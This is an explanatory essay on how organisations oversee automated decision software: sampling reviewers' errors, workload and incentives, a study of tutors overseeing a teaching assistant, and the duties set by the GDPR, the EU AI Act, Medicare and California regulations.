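Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To find out which errors reviewers miss in practice, an office can draw accepted files at random and have a second person assess each one from scratch, without seeing the score or the first decision. Cymek's results support hiding the first decision. Checking a sample takes less work than reviewing every file twice.

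After the child-protection office's supervisor began requiring signatures, 96 of 995 accepted recommendations were wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about ten errors. If second reviewers took 15 minutes to read each file and caught half of the errors, they would take 25 hours and find about five. The office would then estimate its error rate at 5%, about half the true rate. To correct the estimate, it could plant errors in the sample. If the second reviewers caught half of the planted errors, the office could double its count of real ones, provided that both kinds were about equally hard to find.

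*Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the defects in random samples of finished AI output, how serious each one was, and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Defects found after review show what reviewers missed. The paper proposes this for companies that use AI in research and development and does not test it, but any office could keep such a record.

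### Management changes that nobody has tested directly

Measuring errors won't help much if staff notice them and stay silent. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, instead of treating a reviewer's presence as a control. The earlier evidence suggests some ways to provide these conditions, but no experiment has introduced them in a workplace and counted the errors.

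An organisation could promise not to penalise reasoned overrides, even those that turn out to be wrong. An override would count as reasoned if the reviewer pointed to something in the file that the software missed or misread. A written policy may not be enough, because managers in Kremer's experiment paid smaller bonuses for overrides that had led to better results. It would be safer not to tell appraisers whether a reviewer followed the recommendation. Protecting overrides would probably also lead to more wrong ones. The bail judges show how serious that problem can be, so an organisation should measure how often its overrides are right before and after the change.

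Requiring the same paperwork to accept or reject the AI's recommendation is easier to arrange. An office can ask for a one-line reason either way, unlike the Home Office system that campaigners described. The closest test is the annotation experiment on extra effort, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the simplified model of overriding, equal paperwork lowers how certain a reviewer must be to reject the recommendation, but blame for wrong overrides still keeps that threshold above 50%.

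If writing a reason takes a minute, though, writing one for each of 200 outputs takes more than three hours. Staff would soon use a stock phrase for accepting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests lighter kinds of friction, such as an extra click at critical points. Dropping the written reason for rejections might work just as well, but the organisation would lose information about the software's faults.

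A reviewer's caseload should depend on how long a check takes. In the earlier example of 200 outputs a day, the organisation could employ five reviewers to check 40 each, or have one reviewer check 40 and record that nobody checked the other 160. Either would be more honest than having one person sign off all 200. Extra time might not raise the catch rate as much as this arithmetic implies, because Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure and that it may depend on the task.

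Reviewers also need to know how to use their time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. This approach is sensible as long as someone also checks a random sample, because otherwise nobody will discover the AI's unknown weaknesses.

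### Reporting a faulty system, and seeing something happen

Staff need a way to report suspected faults to someone with the power to pause the software, because correcting one file doesn't fix the fault for later cases. Suppose ten caseworkers each override a low score because the system failed to import a health record. Each may think the failure is a one-off, and an eleventh caseworker may miss it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes correcting single outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which someone looks across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. The person who receives the reports will have to investigate some false alarms. They also need to reply to staff, who will otherwise probably stop reporting.

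The best evidence on this last point comes from a small study of oversight as everyday work, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

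The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they found the task repetitive and, in one tutor's words, "like a chore". In the first workshop, they complained mainly that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first. The tutors mentioned the oversight work less and less over time.

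In week 9, the researchers introduced a new interface and revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. The tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to read and to share interesting ones with colleagues. Nearly all of them rated their sense of mastery higher than before. They were still unsure whether their work had any effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't fix this when overseers never see the results of their interventions.

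The study did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. It shows how oversight felt to eight people, which is some guide to whether staff will keep doing it carefully. The tutors also gave contradictory comments, sometimes objecting in one conversation to what they had wanted in another, because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give. None of the remedies above would solve this problem. Until the teaching team made that decision, the tutors had no fixed standard for judging whether many of the assistant's answers were errors.

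## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Many organisations have a legal reason to include a human reviewer, even one who does very little. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside this rule, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much the reviewer must do. They have paid much less attention to the manager who sets the reviewer's targets.

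### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions of this kind only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

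None of this applies if a person makes the decision, which gives organisations a reason to have someone click "approve" on every output. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* suggests that lenders may have thought a human reviewer kept them outside Article 22 even if the reviewer usually followed the credit score.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that position much harder to defend in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies these scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

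The German court hearing the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the ruling also settled a dispute by confirming that people don't have to object before Article 22 protects them, because the article prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies.

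It is hard to measure whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have simply followed the scores, or they may have read every file and found the same unpaid debts that had lowered them. To tell which, a court would need to know what staff would have decided with the same files but different scores. Allegheny County's software fault provided that comparison, but most organisations have no equivalent.

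Courts can more easily examine what reviewers have the power to do. Mike's review of national rulings finds that human review does not satisfy Article 22 when reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud as automated, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

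This test can apply indirectly to a manager's target. A European insurer that told its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of a forecast, as naviHealth did in the United States, would struggle to argue that the staff did not draw strongly on the forecast. But Article 22 would not forbid the target. The insurer could try to rely on one of the article's exceptions and offer human review to anyone who asked for it.

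Mike also argues that several automated steps can together amount to a decision, and that flagging people or moving them down a ranking can count as one if it affects their later opportunities. On this reading, a score that repeatedly put a family at the bottom of a queue might fall under Article 22 even if no official refused the family anything. This is one scholar's interpretation of the cases, not a settled rule.

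A later CJEU ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), helps people find errors that a reviewer has missed. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* describes how a woman failed to get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company that made the assessment had to explain its logic clearly enough for her to contest the result. The company could not refuse just by citing a trade secret, because a court or regulator has to weigh that interest against hers. The explanation covers how the system used her data, but it might not reveal that a reviewer had a target for agreeing with the system.

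The original Article 22 still applies, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR under which, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own.

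### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act lists what a reviewer needs in order to oversee a "high-risk" system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR determines which decisions count as automated. High-risk systems include those for hiring and managing workers, assessing credit and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include child-protection scores.

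Article 14 applies mainly to the *provider*, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
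- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the employer or agency that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of these. The students in the 1999 flight simulation knew that the aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act does too little about causes of automation bias in the workplace, because it puts this duty on providers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many files a caseworker must close in a day.

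Article 26's requirement that reviewers have "authority" comes closest to constraining managers. A caseworker who needs a supervisor's signature to override a score arguably lacks that authority, as does one who risks dismissal for missing a target. However, the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing oversight. An employer could argue that this freedom covers performance targets, and a regulator could reply that a target which penalises overrides removes the required authority. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not apply yet.

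The Act prescribes a specific form of review for only one kind of system. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces from a distance, before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum work is exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. Cymek's experiments on paired inspectors suggest that separate checks are important, since people search less thoroughly when they can see a colleague's answer.

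The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package of changes known as the digital omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date:

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support staff in developing AI literacy (Article 4) | Applies now, in a weaker form |
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Start on 2 December 2027 |
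| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 |
| The same duties for other older systems | Apply only if the design changes significantly |

A system counts as "older" if it is already on the market or in use when the high-risk rules start. A private lender that installs a credit system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly may therefore never have to comply with Article 26. Other companies can also buy the same unchanged model later without taking on those duties. Systems built on large language models may lose this exemption sooner because their developers update them often, but that depends on what regulators count as a significant change.

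The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Going by its recitals, the regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without rewriting them. It also requires the Commission to specify where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the provider's duties can be limited.

The AI literacy duty is the part of the Act that most directly affects reviewers' preparation today. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This change hurts reviewers who don't understand the system they oversee more than those whose main problem is lack of time or a supervisor's disapproval.

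### Medicare and California

Since January 2024, Medicare rules have required private insurers in Medicare Advantage to use the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when they judge whether care is medically necessary. A doctor or another suitable health professional must also review any refusal made on medical grounds.

The agency that runs Medicare applied this to forecasts like naviHealth's in guidance from February 2024. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end the care based on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient before sending a notice that payment will stop. The agency proposed further rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

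This requires more than a person's involvement, since a doctor who signs a denial without reading the notes would break the rule. But a target can still affect decisions that comply with the rule. Suppose an insurer reassesses 100 patients on their forecast dates and finds that 60 clearly need more care, 20 clearly don't and 20 are borderline. If staff have a target that limits total days of care, most of the 20 borderline patients may lose their care, even though each file contains a proper individual assessment. An auditor who read the files one by one would probably find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to compare decisions on similar patients by staff with and without the target to detect its effect.

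California's privacy regulator has tried to define what a reviewer must do. Its regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making about jobs, pay, credit, housing, education or healthcare. Such a business must tell people about the technology, explain how it used it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The technology does not count as a substantial replacement if there is "human involvement", which requires a reviewer to:

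- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that were already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not apply to government agencies, so they would not cover the child-protection office even if it were in California.

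An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The regulator removed that part in 2025, which made the final version narrower than the SCHUFA ruling. If a lender's staff understand a score, read each file and can overrule the score, but still give it decisive weight, European law may treat the score as the decision, while California's rules probably would not. California's approach is easier for a business to apply because the business can check what its reviewers know and do, and doesn't have to estimate how strongly the score influenced them.

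The requirement to analyse other relevant information could limit the caseloads a manager sets. If a proper analysis takes 12 minutes and staff have two, the business will find it hard to show that they had done it. The definition is harder to use against penalties for overriding the system, because it does not mention targets, appraisals or bonuses. An employee may have formal authority to change a decision and still expect a smaller bonus for doing so.

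### Assumptions that Europe's data protection supervisor rejects

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists assumptions that lead organisations to rely too much on human review. It rejects the idea that a decision no longer counts as automated if a person supervises it. It also warns against assuming that reviewers have the authority and tools to override the system, that explanations necessarily improve oversight, or that reviewers can make up for a defective system.

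One of its examples is Poland's public employment service, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The supervisor in the child-protection office might be under similar pressure.

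The paper recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then plan its safeguards as if the system operated alone. It would gain much less from adding a nominal reviewer, because the reviewer's presence would no longer justify weaker safeguards elsewhere.

Heavy reliance on a tool is still hard to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, the software Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. According to the Supervisor's paper, this may reflect trust in the tool, but it is a reason to question whether officers were exercising independent judgement.

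The paper deals with managers more openly than any of the binding rules. It argues that reviewers can exercise their powers only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system. It recommends regular external audits of training, time and whether the organisation's culture encourages staff to challenge the system, and cites the Joint Research Centre's experiment as evidence that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. But the paper is advice and expressly avoids interpreting the law, so an employer would not break a rule merely by ignoring it.

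### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks better definitions of oversight will not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required staff to keep their discretion, and some called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide.

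Green's second criticism is that these policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes an algorithm seem acceptable without correcting its faults. If critics object that its output is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that the algorithm only gives advice and that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the output.

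The first criticism looks too sweeping in light of later evidence. Social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial made better choices when they could see a risk score, and their freedom to ignore it seems to have done no harm. The second is harder to test, because a survey of policies can't show how many flawed systems agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. Still, the defence Green describes is common. UnitedHealth pointed to its doctors and the Home Office to its caseworkers when critics accused their software of influencing decisions.

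Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. They would need to explain why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review this justification and could reject it. This would shift the burden of proof from the people harmed by a system to the institution that wants to use it.

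This could apply to the manager who sets the target, but only if the agency tests oversight under staff's real working conditions and repeats the test when those conditions change. In the child-protection example, an approval based on the original 40% catch rate would have been useless once the supervisor's signature rule cut that rate to 4%.

A fair test also has to include the decisions people make without the software. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. If an agency has to prove that its software and reviewers work well together, but never has to examine its existing process, it may keep that process even when it is worse. A small agency may also lack the money and time for a test. It might reasonably rely on evidence from a similar office, but not if the two offices give their staff very different caseloads or targets.

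### Reasons for review besides accuracy

The main reply to Green is that correcting errors is only one purpose of human review. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe several others, including protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable for the decision. Article 22 also gives people the right to express their point of view, whether or not this makes decisions more accurate on average.

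If an agency stops someone's benefits because software has misread their work history, that person may want to explain, and to know who is responsible. They may also feel that a decision about their livelihood deserves the attention of someone who can understand the explanation. A society could reasonably decide to let people argue their case even if doing so produced slightly more errors overall.

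But this reply supports some kinds of review much better than others. A person gains little from explaining their circumstances to an official who can't change the result. A caseworker's signature also provides little accountability if a supervisor's target left the caseworker no real choice, a problem Elish described with the term "moral crumple zone". Review does little for dignity when an employee quickly approves every output, because that employee may never speak to anyone affected.

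A hearing for people who contest a decision serves these purposes better, and it may also be more practical. The reviewer in the earlier example had 2.4 minutes for each of 200 outputs. If people contested 5% of the outputs and the reviewer heard only those ten cases, each could get 48 minutes. In that time, the reviewer could read the file, telephone the person and look for evidence that the system never received.

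But many people with good grounds never appeal, so an agency that relied on hearings would still need to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

People who do appeal also need to know what influenced the reviewer. The GDPR and California's regulations can entitle them to information about the software's logic, but neither expressly entitles them to see the reviewer's performance targets. The public learned about naviHealth's 1% limit from reporters who obtained internal documents.
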